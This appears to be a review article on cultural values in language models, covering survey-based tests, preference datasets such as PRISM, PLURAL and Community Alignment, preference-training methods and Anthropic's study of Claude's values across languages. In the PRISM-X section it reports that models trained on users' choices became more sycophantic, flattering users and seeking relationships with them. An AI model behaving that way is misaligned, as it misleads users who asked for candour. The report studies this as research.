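Language seems to play a larger role in a well-known study in *Nature Human Behaviour*. In *Cultural tendencies in generative AI*, Lu, Song and Zhang (2025) gave GPT and ERNIE, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, the same psychological tests in English and in Chinese. In Chinese, both models emphasised the group more and were more likely to explain behaviour by the situation rather than by personality. The difference also affected advice. MIT Sloan's *Generative AI isn't culturally neutral, research finds* describes a task in which GPT had to choose between two slogans for an insurance company. In English it favoured "Your future, your peace of mind", and in Chinese it leaned towards "Your family's future, your promise".

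In *The fragility of "cultural tendencies" in LLMs*, Sun and Wang (2025) object that the study used only two models and as few as four items for some tasks. They tested eight models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and ERNIE 4.5, on 30 to 60 items per task and found that the prompt language had almost no overall effect. A few models differed between languages on a particular task, but none did so consistently. *Nature Human Behaviour* declined to publish the critique, saying it did not fundamentally challenge the study's conclusions.

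The critique shows that the effect is not a general property of language models, but it is not an exact replication. Lu and colleagues had not released their test items, so Sun and Wang wrote new ones, and they also asked the models to justify each answer. In one of their four main experiments, they told the models in both languages to answer as "an average Chinese person". Naming a country has a strong effect itself, so that instruction could easily have hidden any effect of language. Together, the two studies show at most that language affects some models on some tasks. A company choosing a slogan for China would do better to specify the audience than to rely on writing its prompt in Chinese.

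### Claude's answers and Claude's advice

People seldom ask an assistant to rate homosexuality from 1 to 10, but a parent may ask what to do after a son comes out as gay. Pourdavood (2026), in *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?*, tested Claude Sonnet 4 both ways, using 55 WVS questions on which countries disagree strongly. (Claude's constitution is a document in which Anthropic describes the values it wants the model to have.)

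On the direct questions, Claude's answers correlated most strongly with the averages for Germany (.86), the Netherlands (.85) and New Zealand (.84). The United States came 14th at .77, and Libya came last at .28. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, gave almost the same answers. Removing the instruction to complete a survey made Sonnet refuse far more questions but hardly changed the answers it did give.

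Pourdavood also reports that on 31 of 47 questions, Claude's answer lay outside the range of all 90 countries, and calls this "beyond-human extremity". That description is misleading because Pourdavood is comparing one respondent's answers with national averages. Many people rate homosexuality 10 out of 10, but a country's average could reach 10 only if everyone did. One question about drug addicts as neighbours has just two possible answers, coded 1 and 2, and the national averages run from 1.01 to 1.64, so anyone who answers it falls outside the range. Pourdavood acknowledges that answers at the ends of a scale can exaggerate how extreme Claude is. Claude's resemblance to northern Europe is much better evidence of its leanings.

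For the second test, Pourdavood rewrote each question as a request for advice and began some of them with "I'm writing to you from" followed by one of 12 countries. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged which position on the survey's scale each piece of advice implied, and agreed closely with a human coder on a sample of 40. Naming a country shifted the position by only about a tenth of a standard deviation on average, and in three-quarters of the comparisons it made no difference. Only 3.5% of the responses left the matter to the user's own culture or values. Claude was most direct about gender and family, where 80% of its answers clearly recommended one side.

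This is compatible with the finding that models respond to country prompting. Tao and colleagues asked a model to answer as a person from a country, whereas Pourdavood told the model where the user was. A model may reasonably treat the first as a request to play a role and the second as background. Pourdavood's method could also miss useful adaptation. If Claude warned a parent in Egypt about the dangers their gay son might face there, but still advised supporting him, the judge would record no change in values. The result shows that Claude's position stayed the same, but it is weaker evidence that its advice ignored the user's circumstances.

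The study also cannot show that the constitution caused these leanings, because it includes no model trained without one and models from other companies lean the same way. Anthropic has since published a new version, *Claude's Constitution* (2026), by Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, which is more recent than both models tested. Anthropic has also studied the values that Claude expresses in real conversations, in *Claude's values across models and languages*.

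### Whether the answers mean anything

All these tests assume that a model's answers reveal something stable. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, divide this into three assumptions:

1. Stability: the result reflects the model and not the way the researcher asked.
2. Extrapolability: a model that matches a culture on a few issues will match it on others.
3. Steerability: a prompt can reliably make the model represent a particular culture.

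They found problems with all three. Answers changed with the format of the question, agreement on some dimensions did not reliably predict agreement on others, and prompts that named a culture had erratic effects.

Models give consistent answers when the question stays the same. In Rigouts Terryn and Bulté's study, about 87% of repeated answers matched the most common one, even though the researchers varied the randomness setting and the general instructions. But consistent answers can still be biased, and repeating the same question doesn't show whether its wording or the order of the options affects the answer.

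Some questions also make little sense for a model. GPT-4's answer to how important leisure is in its life was sometimes "very important" and sometimes "not at all important", with the explanation that an AI needs no leisure. An average of those answers doesn't represent anyone's values, so Rigouts Terryn and Bulté excluded prompts that did not ask for a human's perspective from their main comparisons.

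A model's answers can also match a country's values by accident. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found that models' answers for different countries clustered near the middle of most scales. A country whose people are near the middle will then appear well represented, even if the model has learned nothing about it. The study therefore compares a model's error for a country with how far the model's answer departs from the global average.

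One response to the reliability problem is to replace rating scales with dilemmas that a model answers in its own words. Karinshak, Hu and colleagues (2024) wrote 900 of these for *LLM-GLOBE*, 100 for each GLOBE dimension. In one, a high position opens up at work, but applying would mean competing with several co-workers. An LLM judge scores each answer from 1 to 7. Choosing to apply would score high on assertiveness, while holding back to protect relationships would score low.

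Dilemmas resemble the advice people ask for, and averaging over 100 of them reduces the influence of any one wording. However, most still offer two courses of action, and the model still has to imagine having colleagues. The country scores also come from a questionnaire filled in by managers, so a 5 from an LLM judge may not represent the same amount of assertiveness as a 5 on the questionnaire. Dilemmas are therefore more useful for comparing models with one another than for measuring a model's exact distance from a country.

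### PLURAL

If naming a country in the prompt only partly works, developers could train a model on people's survey answers instead. Existing preference datasets such as PRISM and Community Alignment have few participants from most non-Western countries. PLURAL, which Agarwal and colleagues released in July 2026, turns the Integrated Values Survey into a preference dataset in four steps:

1. Select the questions. The researchers sorted the survey's questions into 59 groups and kept 41 that concern how people should behave or what is worth pursuing. They dropped groups about perceptions of the world, such as whether elections are fair, and about personal faith or habits.
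2. Select the people. They took 100 respondents from each of 20 countries, matching the population's mix of sex, age and education.
3. Write the examples. For each person and question group, a language model received the person's background and answers. It wrote five everyday dilemmas, each with a response the person would probably prefer and one they would probably reject.
4. Expand the responses. A second prompt turned each short response into the kind of advice an assistant gives, without changing its position.

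GPT-5 Mini, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote the examples in English. One example draws on the answers of a Brazilian woman in her fifties. In it, her co-workers are planning an unofficial strike after two accidents at their factory. The preferred response advises her to protect her job and report the danger through official channels, and the rejected one urges her to join the strike. Another example, for an Indian man over 60, is about whether a rice farmer should switch crops during a drought. The preferred response favours switching to save water for the community.

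Agarwal and colleagues report that the dataset contains about 500,000 triplets, each a prompt and two responses. The procedure they describe would produce at most 410,000 (2,000 people × 41 groups × 5 dilemmas).

The conversion kept much of the difference between countries. A simple program could identify which of five countries a respondent was from with 89% accuracy using the survey answers and 78% using the generated responses, compared with 20% for guessing. In a manual check of 50 triplets, 98% reflected the respondent's answers. Occasional mistakes included a cannabis shop in Japan, where the drug is illegal. A more basic limitation is that the survey never asked the Brazilian woman about a strike at her own factory. A model inferred what she would want to hear, and her general attitude to strikes may not predict her choice after two accidents.

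### What the training changed

The researchers used direct preference optimisation (DPO) to train separate versions of Llama 3.1 8B for India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe. They gave each version the LLM-GLOBE dilemmas and calculated the average distance between its scores and the country's GLOBE scores across the nine dimensions. This distance was 27.7% smaller than the original model's for India, the largest improvement, and 15.7% smaller for Japan, the smallest. Telling the original model which country the user was from reduced the distance by only 1.4% to 6.3%.

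For India, PLURAL also did better than other training data. Training a model on 5,000 PLURAL examples cut the error by 18.1%, while the same number of examples based on invented Indian personas cut it by 7.0%, so the survey answers evidently added something. The effect was much smaller on two versions of Qwen 2.5, which were tested only for Brazil and improved by 6.0% and 6.7%. All of these are small models from 2024, and the leading assistants of late 2026 may respond differently.

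The headline figure also looks less impressive next to the differences between countries:

| | Average distance per dimension, on a 7-point scale |
|---|---|
| Untrained model from India's scores | 1.30 |
| Model trained for India from India's scores | 0.94 |
| One country from another | 0.49 |
| One trained model from another | 0.09 |

After training, the Indian model's scores were still almost twice as far from India's as two countries' scores typically are from each other. Training for India reduced the error by 0.36, but the five trained models differed by only 0.09 on average, so a model trained on Japanese or Brazilian answers would probably have come nearly as close to India's scores. Much of the improvement seems to be a shift that all five models shared, perhaps away from the untrained model's Western defaults or towards the style of the training examples. Scoring each model against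 the other four countries would show how much of the improvement was specific to its own country.

Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the trained models kept only 18% of the variation between countries. They attribute part of the loss to DPO, because ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred responses kept up to 30%. Training hardly changed the models' scores on gender equality, possibly because safety training had already set their answers on that subject. If so, matching some countries more closely would require a model to give women and men less equal advice, and developers would have to decide whether they wanted that.

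### What "typical of my country" measures

Agarwal and colleagues also recruited 176 people online to compare responses to the dilemmas without knowing which model had written them. Each person saw ten dilemmas and chose the response "more typical of values commonly held" in their country. The table shows the estimated probability that they would choose the PLURAL model's response:

| Compared with | India | Brazil | Japan | Overall |
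|---|---|---|---|---|
| The untrained model | 72% | 58% | 71% | 66% |
| The model trained on Community Alignment | 62% | 52% | Not tested | 57% |

The results for Brazil and the overall result against Community Alignment could be due to chance. The researchers also chose the 36 dilemmas on which the two models' automatic scores differed most. This made the differences easier to see, but the preference would probably be weaker on ordinary questions.

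The question measures people's beliefs about their compatriots, which may differ from the compatriots' values. Pluralistic ignorance, as in the office where everyone dreads client dinners, can affect a whole country. One Japanese participant described Japanese society as valuing harmony but personally cared more about individual expression. If most Japanese people feel the same way, the "typical" response describes their society's reputation rather than their own values.

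The survey behind PLURAL asked people about their *own* values, so the training data and the human test measure different things, and a model could succeed on one and fail on the other. A familiar detail can also make a response seem typical. When the Indian model suggested a WhatsApp group for organising a family reunion, one participant called it "quintessentially Indian", although the suggestion is weak evidence of how Indians weigh family against work.

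The researchers sensibly asked about the country because their participants in India and Brazil were mostly young men, whose own values could not represent the whole country's. People can report on more than themselves, and shared beliefs about a society do affect how people behave. But their answers don't show whether anyone would want the response. The participants also said which response was closer to their own values, but Agarwal and colleagues did not analyse those answers. They might have been more useful than the answers about the country to a developer deciding how an assistant should treat Indian users.

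### Knowing, representing and adopting values

Researchers often describe a model that matches a country's survey answers as "aligned" with that country. The word covers three abilities that an assistant might need for different reasons. Suppose someone in India asks whether to leave a secure job to start a business. The assistant could know how Indians tend to regard security and ambition, describe how a cautious Indian parent might see the decision, or give more cautious advice itself because the user is Indian.

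Knowing a population's values is the least controversial of these. It helps an assistant explain why relatives might object to a plan, or correct someone who thinks that all Indians would object. The best test is to ask a model for the whole distribution of answers, because an average hides disagreement. The main argument against training models to memorise such figures is that they go out of date, and an assistant that can search the web can look them up. Most tests don't measure this knowledge directly, because they ask a model to pick an answer, and a model that can report what Russians think may still pick badly. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (Veselovsky, Argin and colleagues, 2025) found that models often had local knowledge but used it much more when the prompt stated the cultural context.

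Representing a population's values on request is useful to novelists, teachers and companies that want to anticipate how people will react. These users know that the answer is a performance, but it risks reducing a varied population to one imagined person. In Durmus and colleagues' study, for example, the model presented a view held by 31% of Russians as the typical Russian's answer. MIT Sloan recommends that companies prompt a model to answer as "an average person living in China". That may produce ideas worth testing, but it can't replace asking Chinese customers. An assistant can reduce the risk by offering several perspectives and indicating how common each one is.

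Advising an individual user according to their country's values is much harder to justify. Supporters can point out that no advice is free of values, so an assistant that ignores the user's country will apply its developer's values instead. Users in Bangladesh and Sweden also face different laws and family expectations, and advice that suits one may harm the other. Pourdavood contrasts this pluralist argument with the universalist one that everyone should get advice based on equality and personal freedom.

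Another objection to adopting national averages doesn't depend on universal values. Averages are a poor guide to any one person, and someone who asks an assistant for advice may be trying to get away from what everyone around them thinks. The user with the business idea, for example, already knows what a cautious parent would say. An assistant that adopted the average would also adopt the prejudices it reflects. Agarwal and colleagues kept the survey's answers unchanged, so PLURAL contains advice arguing that bribery is justifiable or that men have more right to a job than women, where respondents held those views. Including such advice is reasonable in research data, but that hardly justifies giving it to someone because of where they live.

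The practical part of the pluralist argument requires an assistant to know a country's values, not to adopt them. An assistant can tell the Indian user how family members may react and what they could lose if the business fails, then help them decide by their own priorities. It would need to learn those priorities from the user, as it would any other preference. This approach relies less on guesses about the user, though the assistant is still not neutral, because it has to decide which considerations to mention and when to disagree.

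Some default values are unavoidable, and *Living constitutions* (2026) argues that communities should write their own for the models they use. Its example is a Danish constitution for AI that begins with existing laws and traditions and treats the law as a minimum. This has an advantage over copying survey averages, because people can debate and change a written document, whereas nobody agreed that an average should guide an assistant. But Danes disagree with one another, so an assistant that follows a constitution most of them support could still give an individual Dane unwelcome advice.

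## Preferences for how an AI behaves

Researchers study what people want from an assistant by asking them to describe or rate the AI they would like, or by recording which of several responses they choose. The two methods can produce different results. A user might say they want frank advice and then choose the reply that flatters them. Developers train models mainly on choices, so a model may never learn a preference that people state but don't act on when choosing.

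### What people say they want

*How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI* (Ge, Xu and colleagues, 2024) compared 127 European Americans, 105 African Americans and 116 people in China. The study started from a theory in cultural psychology that European Americans tend to see a person as separate from their surroundings and acting on them, while Chinese people tend to see a person as connected to their surroundings and shaped by them. African Americans are familiar with both views. If these views extend to AI, Chinese participants should care less than European Americans about controlling it and more about feeling connected to it, with African Americans in between.

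Each participant read about one of six imagined future AI systems, such as a tutor, a home manager or a monitor of endangered species. They rated how important it was for people to control what the AI does, and how important it was to have a sense of connection with it. They also chose one description from each of nine pairs, such as an AI with feelings or one without.

| | European Americans | African Americans | Chinese |
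|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of control (1 to 5) | 4.21 | 4.08 | 3.72 |
| Importance of connection (1 to 5) | 2.61 | 3.13 | 3.81 |
| Chose an AI with feelings | 24% | 44% | 82% |
| Chose an AI with autonomy | 28% | 48% | 76% |

The results mostly fit the theory, although the two American groups did not differ significantly on control. The differences between Chinese participants and the others remained after adjusting for age, gender, income and familiarity with AI. A habit of giving high or low ratings cannot explain them, because Chinese participants rated control lower than the other groups did and connection higher. They still thought control mattered, and rated it almost as highly as connection.

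The main weakness is that the participants didn't use an AI. Someone who likes the idea of a house computer with feelings may not want a chatbot that says it is sad. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) used a more concrete question. Participants talked with a chatbot and then said, in their native language, whether they would prefer a more or less humanlike one. Its main finding is that a humanlike design made people see the chatbot as more human, but affected engagement and trust differently around the world.

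Average ratings can be misleading, even when people have seen an AI at work. *CompanionSim* (2026) studied reactions to AI that behaves like a companion in four countries, including Britain and Nigeria. Nigerians gave the highest ratings, but the effect of the companionable behaviour did not differ significantly between countries. Their ratings may reflect a more positive view of AI in general rather than a particular desire for a companion.

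In a broader study, *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) analysed short instructions that 1,500 people from 75 countries wrote for an imagined AI in late 2023. Truthfulness was the most common request, appearing in 49% of the instructions. Friendliness, usefulness, politeness and safety each appeared in 21% to 23%.

People who asked for truth meant different things by it. Some wanted expert consensus, some wanted every side of an argument, and some wanted unpopular views that they thought other people would censor. People also disagreed about whether an AI should seem human. Of the about 15% who mentioned the subject, 57% wanted a humanlike AI and 33% did not. One participant thought that "a false compassion would go a long way", while another called a social AI "very creepy". Many also attached conditions, such as that an AI should sound human only if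 the user asks it to.

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found that Latin Americans were 13 percentage points less likely to ask for truthfulness, and people from Germanic Europe were 21 points more likely to ask for caution. But men were 13 points less likely than other participants to ask for friendliness, and people with a graduate degree were 11 points more likely to ask for truthfulness, so region was not obviously more informative than gender or education. The researchers ran many comparisons without prior hypotheses, so some of these differences may be due to chance. Two people coding the same answers agreed only moderately (0.49, corrected for chance). Participants who didn't mention truth may also have taken it for granted.

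### Why choices can differ from stated wishes

The same participants talked with real models and rated the responses. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale checked 50 of these conversations and found 12 responses that made factual claims. Nine of those responses contained at least one error. In two cases, the user picked the response with the most mistakes. These users may well have wanted the truth, but they could not tell which response was true, so training on their choices would still have rewarded the errors.

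Measured preferences also depend on whether people rate responses or pick a favourite. In *Human Preferences for Constructive Interactions in Language Model Alignment*, Kyrychenko, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025) analysed the same conversations with software that scores text for qualities such as compassion and rudeness. Participants preferred well-reasoned, nuanced responses and disliked ones that told personal stories. Rude or disrespectful responses got lower ratings on average but were more likely to be someone's favourite, especially in conversations about controversial subjects. A dataset that records only favourites would therefore make rudeness look more popular than the ratings do.

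### How choices train a model

To turn choices into training, developers need a formula that links them to the quality of the responses. Most use the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each response a score and predicts how often people will prefer one to another. If response A has score *a* and response B has score *b*, then

probability that A is preferred = exp(*a*) / (exp(*a*) + exp(*b*))

The probability depends only on the difference between the scores. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 1 gives 73%. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward model learns to assign scores that make people's recorded choices as probable as possible.

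Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same formula, but calculates a response's score from the language model itself:

score = β × ln(probability under the model in training / probability under the original model)

A response's score is positive if training has made the response more likely and negative if training has made it less likely. The number β controls how strongly the method keeps the model close to its original behaviour. For each recorded choice, training reduces the loss, which is −ln(probability that the chosen response is preferred).

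Suppose the Osaka user chose a finished e-mail over three paragraphs of advice, and β is 0.5. Before training, both scores are 0, so the formula gives the e-mail a 50% chance of being chosen and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the e-mail and halves that of the advice, the scores become 0.35 and −0.35. The formula now gives the e-mail a 67% chance, and the loss falls to 0.41.

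Neither method, in its standard form, accounts for who made each choice. If 60 out of 100 people choose the e-mail, the best-fitting scores differ by 0.41, whether 60 people always want e-mails and 40 always want advice, or all 100 lean slightly towards e-mails. A system that maximises the score will write an e-mail for everyone, which fails 40 people in the first case but hardly matters in the second.

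### PRISM

To find out who prefers what, researchers need datasets that link choices to the people who made them. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited the 1,500 people whose written instructions Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale later analysed. Participants described themselves and what they wanted from an AI, then each held about six conversations, two on any topic, two on something important to them, and two on something controversial in their community. Up to four models answered the opening message. The participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect" and continued with the highest-rated model. The 21 models dated from 2023 and included GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2 and Llama 7B, all of which developers have since replaced.

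The participants were born in 75 countries, but they were all English-speaking crowd workers and were disproportionately white, Western and educated. Britain and the United States supplied about 300 people each, matched to the census by age, gender and ethnicity. The remaining 900 or so came from 33 national samples, an average of about 27 people per country. A Mexican participant had to write to the models in English, so the data may not represent what the same person would want in Spanish, let alone what Mexicans who speak no English would want.

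Kirk and colleagues found only weak correlations between the qualities people had said were important beforehand and the reasons they later gave for their choices. They caution that the conversation topics and available models may explain part of the mismatch. For example, someone who values creativity has little reason to reward it when asking about a visa. People also disagreed about whether an AI should reflect their values or culture, with ratings spread widely around an average of 54 out of 100.

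Models' popularity varied by region. Compared with their overall rankings, PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among Americans, Llama 7B seven places lower in Asia, and Mistral 7B seven places higher in Africa. These shifts are weak evidence of cultural preferences, because rankings based on only 100 people were very unstable, and rankings also changed with the subject of the conversation.

Disagreement within a country is easier to show. In the American sample, even the most popular model was the favourite only 45% of the time when raters compared it with three others. Selecting a model using men's ratings alone also tended to give other participants a model they liked less. A national dataset made up mostly of young men could cause the same problem.

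### Preferences that the options hide

People can only choose from the responses they are shown. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss." A religious user might want a reply that describes faith as a source of strength, while a secular user might prefer to read that healing takes time. If all four responses are secular, both users will choose a secular one. The dataset will then not record the difference in their preferences, and no training method can recover it.

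The study, first appearing in 2025, measured how common this problem is by testing people and models on the same 60 everyday prompts. The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 prompts in a local language, with four responses to each. Researchers prepared three of the responses, two representing opposite values and one in between. The fourth was Llama 3.3 70B's ordinary response.

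The analysis used the two Inglehart–Welzel dimensions, which run from traditional to secular-rational values and from survival to self-expression values. Choosing the secular or self-expressive response scored 1, the balanced one 0.5, and the traditional or survival-oriented one 0. Each person's scores were averaged for each dimension, excluding choices of Llama's ordinary response. In every country, the most common scores were near the middle, but substantial numbers of people leaned towards each combination of values. Knowing that someone was French or Indian therefore left much of their preference unexplained.

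The researchers then had 21 open and commercial models answer the prompts in their own words, and used GPT-4o to judge how each answer compared with the balanced response. In English, nearly all the models' scores were on the secular and self-expressive side. They matched only 41% of human preference scores. The bias was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models became more traditional. All 21 models are older than the leading assistants of late 2026, which may behave differently.

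Zhang and colleagues calculated the 41% by taking the lowest model score on each dimension and counting the people whose scores were at least that high on both, so it is not the share of the models' responses that people liked. Adding one model with more traditional answers to the existing 21 could raise the figure. The human and model scores are also not quite comparable, because a model could score 1 with an answer only slightly more secular than the balanced response, while a person had to choose a response that the researchers had written to be clearly secular.

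The sets of responses that models would offer to people provide more direct evidence. When a model generated four responses independently, an average of only 15% of the sets contained at least one traditional response, and 30% contained one that favoured survival values. Four responses are too few to reliably include a rare type. If 4% of a model's responses are traditional, four independent responses have a 15% chance of including at least one (1 − 0.96⁴). The model would have to write 17 responses to raise that chance to 50%, which is more than people would want to compare. Making the model's choice of words more random didn't reliably help, because this can vary the phrasing without changing the values.

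### Negatively correlated sampling

Zhang and colleagues' solution is to make the responses depend on one another, so that including one kind makes a similar one less likely. They call this negatively correlated sampling. It can be as simple as asking a model to write four responses at once that "represent diverse values". After writing a secular reply to the bereaved user, the model is then more likely to write a religious one.

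With this instruction, the share of sets containing a traditional response rose from 15% to 60%, and the share containing a survival-oriented one rose from 30% to 53%. If 4% of independent responses are traditional, a set would need about 22 of them to have a 60% chance of containing a traditional one. The instruction never mentioned religion, tradition or security, so the models evidently could write such responses but rarely did so by default.

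To test whether better options also improve training, the researchers took the opening prompts from PRISM and compared three sets of responses: independent responses from a single Llama model, PRISM's original responses from 21 models, and responses from a single Llama model using negatively correlated sampling. GPT-4o chose the response that better fitted a particular value, and the researchers fine-tuned two Llama models on those choices. Models fine-tuned on either of the first two sets beat the originals in only about half of the comparisons, no better than chance. Those fine-tuned on the negatively correlated responses won about 70% to 90%, so varying one model's responses helped more than adding models.

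The same GPT-4o judge chose the training examples and graded the results. This fairly tests whether a model can learn a preference from the options, but it does not show that religious or secular people would like the adapted model. A model that has to write a "traditional" reply may also produce a caricature, such as a sermon that few believers would want. A person who rejects the sermon may still want some mention of faith.

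Zhang and colleagues used the method to build Community Alignment, a preference dataset from the same five countries. The people who compared responses for it were separate from the 15,000 survey respondents.

| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Countries | 75 | 5 |
| Comparisons | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Comparisons not in English | 1% | 66% |
| Typical number of conversations per person | 6 | 26 |
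| Source of the first responses | Up to four models, independently | Three negatively correlated responses and one ordinary one |

In Community Alignment, at least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how much people disagree about the same options. PRISM covers many more countries, but usually has only one person's judgement of each set of responses. Neither dataset can show what most of the world's users want, because PRISM's national samples are tiny and Community Alignment leaves out Africa, the Middle East and East Asia.

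### Tailoring to individuals

In September 2025, 530 of PRISM's participants, from 52 countries, returned to try models trained on their earlier choices. Kirk, Leqi and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, compared four versions of Llama 3.1:

- the original model;
- a version trained with DPO on all PRISM participants' choices pooled together;
- a version that also learned a short numerical code for each participant, which represents that person as a mixture of patterns shared across users;
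- a version without further training, which received a written description of the participant in its prompt.

Participants did not know which version was which. They chose their favourite first reply, continued the conversation with all four and then rated them.

| Version | Favourite first reply | Rating compared with the original (100-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with individual codes | 31.8% | +5.8 |
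| Trained on pooled choices | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Original model | 22.0% | – |
| Given a description of the participant | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Training on real people's choices helped, but adding individual codes improved on training with pooled choices by only about 1.5 points. Participants' preferences in these conversations evidently had a lot in common. The gain may also have been small because the model had little data on each person, just six conversations from 2023.

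The written descriptions did worst when they contained only demographic details such as age, gender and employment. That version had an average rating of 52, compared with 59 when GPT-4o also summarised the person's stated wishes and past conversations, and 65 for the model with individual codes. The versions that used descriptions wrote shorter replies, which is much of the reason they were rated lower, and a leading assistant would probably use a description better than these small models did. Still, the results give no reason to think that a model can guess what someone wants from a few demographic facts.

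The preferences seemed fairly stable. When participants saw the instructions they had written two years earlier, 92% agreed that these still reflected what they wanted, even though the share who used AI daily had risen from 5% to 32%. Some may have agreed because they were reluctant to reject what they had written. Almost half made edits, but most were small.

The two trained versions got better ratings, but they were also more sycophantic (they agreed with and flattered users too readily) and tried harder to form a relationship with the user. Participants gave higher ratings to replies with either trait, even after Kirk and colleagues controlled for length. Someone who says they want the truth may reward flattery without noticing it, and a model that adapts to that person's choices will then flatter them more. Their stated wishes could serve as a check, for example by stopping a model from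 learning to flatter someone who has asked for candour.

### Tailoring to countries

Oh, Deepak and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*, used PRISM to adapt reward models to seven countries: Chile, South Africa, New Zealand, Australia, Mexico, Israel and Canada. Their method, SCPO, begins with a general reward model and has two steps:

1. Filter the comparisons. The researchers keep those where the general model disagrees with the country's participants, on the grounds that the rest teach nothing distinctive.
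2. Weight the comparisons. They give less influence to those where the general model disagrees most strongly, since these are more likely to be mistakes or extreme opinions.

Suppose a Chilean participant prefers response A to response B. If the general model gives A a 70% chance of winning, the basic version of the filter drops the comparison. At 45%, the comparison keeps most of its weight, and at 5%, it stays but counts for very little.

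The researchers then tested how often each reward model predicted the choices of people from the same country whose data it had not seen. Guessing would be right half the time. These are averages over the seven countries:

| General reward model | No country training | Trained on all the country's comparisons | Best version of SCPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant, an older and smaller model | 58.5% | 62.1% | 63.4% |
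| Tülu 3, a newer and larger model | 62.5% | 62.9% | 63.0% |

National data improved the weaker model but made almost no difference to the stronger one. That improvement may have little to do with nationality, because any training on PRISM would have made the model more familiar with that kind of conversation. Like PLURAL, the study did not test whether a model trained for Chile predicts Chileans' choices better than one trained for Canada does. The tests were also small. The researchers set aside about 15% of each country's participants for testing, so a country with 30 participants would have had only four or five people in its test.

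Filtering alone reduced the OpenAssistant model's average accuracy to 47%, below chance, because a model trained only on disagreements learns to reject responses that nearly everyone likes. This result suggests that a culture should not be defined only by how it differs from the majority, since different cultures also share preferences. Chileans and Canadians, for example, both want recommendations for restaurants that exist. The researchers caution that a disagreement with the general model may not reflect an authentic cultural preference, and that treating a country as one group can hide the wishes of minorities within it.

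### How well country predicts a preference

Ge and colleagues provide the strongest case for using a person's country to predict what they want from an AI, because they found large differences between groups. But cultural group accounted for only 5% of the variation in how important people thought control was, and 17% for connection. Given one Chinese and one European American participant, the averages and spreads imply that a guess that the American cared more about control would be right roughly 65% of the time, and a guess that the Chinese participant cared more about connection would be right about 79% of the time. Country is therefore a useful clue about connection, but it is a crude way to group these participants. On connection, African Americans' average was almost as far from European Americans' (0.52 points) as from that of the Chinese participants (0.68).

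People's choices suggest an even weaker link, although no method predicts them well. In *PRISM-X*, GPT-4o received a participant's demographic details, stated wishes, self-description and four conversations, but identified their favourite model only 40% of the time, against 25% for guessing. The model participants ranked first was also the one they rated highest only 69% of the time. When choices are this inconsistent, a small gain in prediction from national data could understate real differences between countries. PRISM's English-speaking crowd workers may also resemble one another more than their compatriots do.

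Developers still have to choose a default for new users, and evidence about national preferences is useful here. It can show whose preferences are missing from a dataset and which kinds of response users should be able to choose. It can also suggest a starting style, such as a more formal tone in one country than in another, provided that users can easily change it.

Beyond that, the case for acting on nationality is weak, because there are better ways to find out what a person wants, such as using preferences they have stated or ratings they have given. Participants in *PRISM-X* also found these methods more acceptable, scoring them an average of 74 on a 100-point scale, compared with 53 for methods that infer preferences from things like demographics or chat history.

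The harm a wrong guess could do also matters. A slightly too formal greeting does little harm, but a bereaved Brazilian who has lost their faith may find a reply about God's comfort painful, even if many other Brazilians would welcome it. An assistant can begin with plain sympathy and talk about faith if the user does.

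## Assistants in use

Most evidence on preferences comes from people whom researchers recruited to compare responses. Companies that run assistants can also study ordinary conversations, where people want help with their own e-mails, plans and quarrels. In July 2026 Anthropic published such a study of its assistant, Claude, in 20 languages. Claude's responses expressed different values in different languages, but Anthropic doesn't yet know why, or whether the differences are a problem.

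### How Anthropic measured Claude's values

The study began with a list of 3,307 values from Anthropic's *Values in the wild*, which had analysed Claude's conversations from one week in February 2025. It had five steps:

1. Shorten the list. The researchers grouped values with similar meanings by hand, which left 339.
2. Sample conversations. They took 309,815 in which a user had given Claude a subjective task. The sample drew equally on three models (Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7) and 20 languages, with roughly 5,000 conversations for each combination.
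3. Label them. Claude marked each of the 339 values as present or absent in the responses. It also labelled the task, the topic and the values that the user expressed.
4. Control for what users brought. The researchers adjusted statistically for task, topic and users' values.
5. Look for patterns. A statistical technique found groups of values that tended to appear together, and arranged them along four axes.

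The fourth step matters because Claude tends to mirror its users. In *Values in the wild*, Claude strongly supported the user's values in 28% of conversations. If Hindi speakers wrote more warmly than Russian speakers, Claude would probably respond more warmly in Hindi, even if it treated the two languages alike.

A simplified, invented example shows how an axis works. Suppose warmth and encouragement each count +1, and rigour and accuracy each count −1. A response that expresses warmth, encouragement and accuracy scores +1, and one that expresses only rigour and accuracy scores −2. The real axes give different weights to many values, and a language's position is the average over its conversations. These are the languages that Anthropic singles out on each axis:

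| Axis | Towards the first | Towards the second |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth or rigour | Hindi, Arabic | English, Russian |
| Candour or execution | Dutch | Indonesian |
| Deference or caution | Arabic | English |
| Depth or brevity | English | Arabic |

Languages differed most on the first two axes. In Hindi and Arabic, Claude was more polite, used more humour and affirmed people's ideas more. In English and Russian, it more often challenged assumptions, corrected details and asked for evidence. "Execution" means concentrating on a polished, confident result, while "candour" means admitting uncertainty and mistakes.

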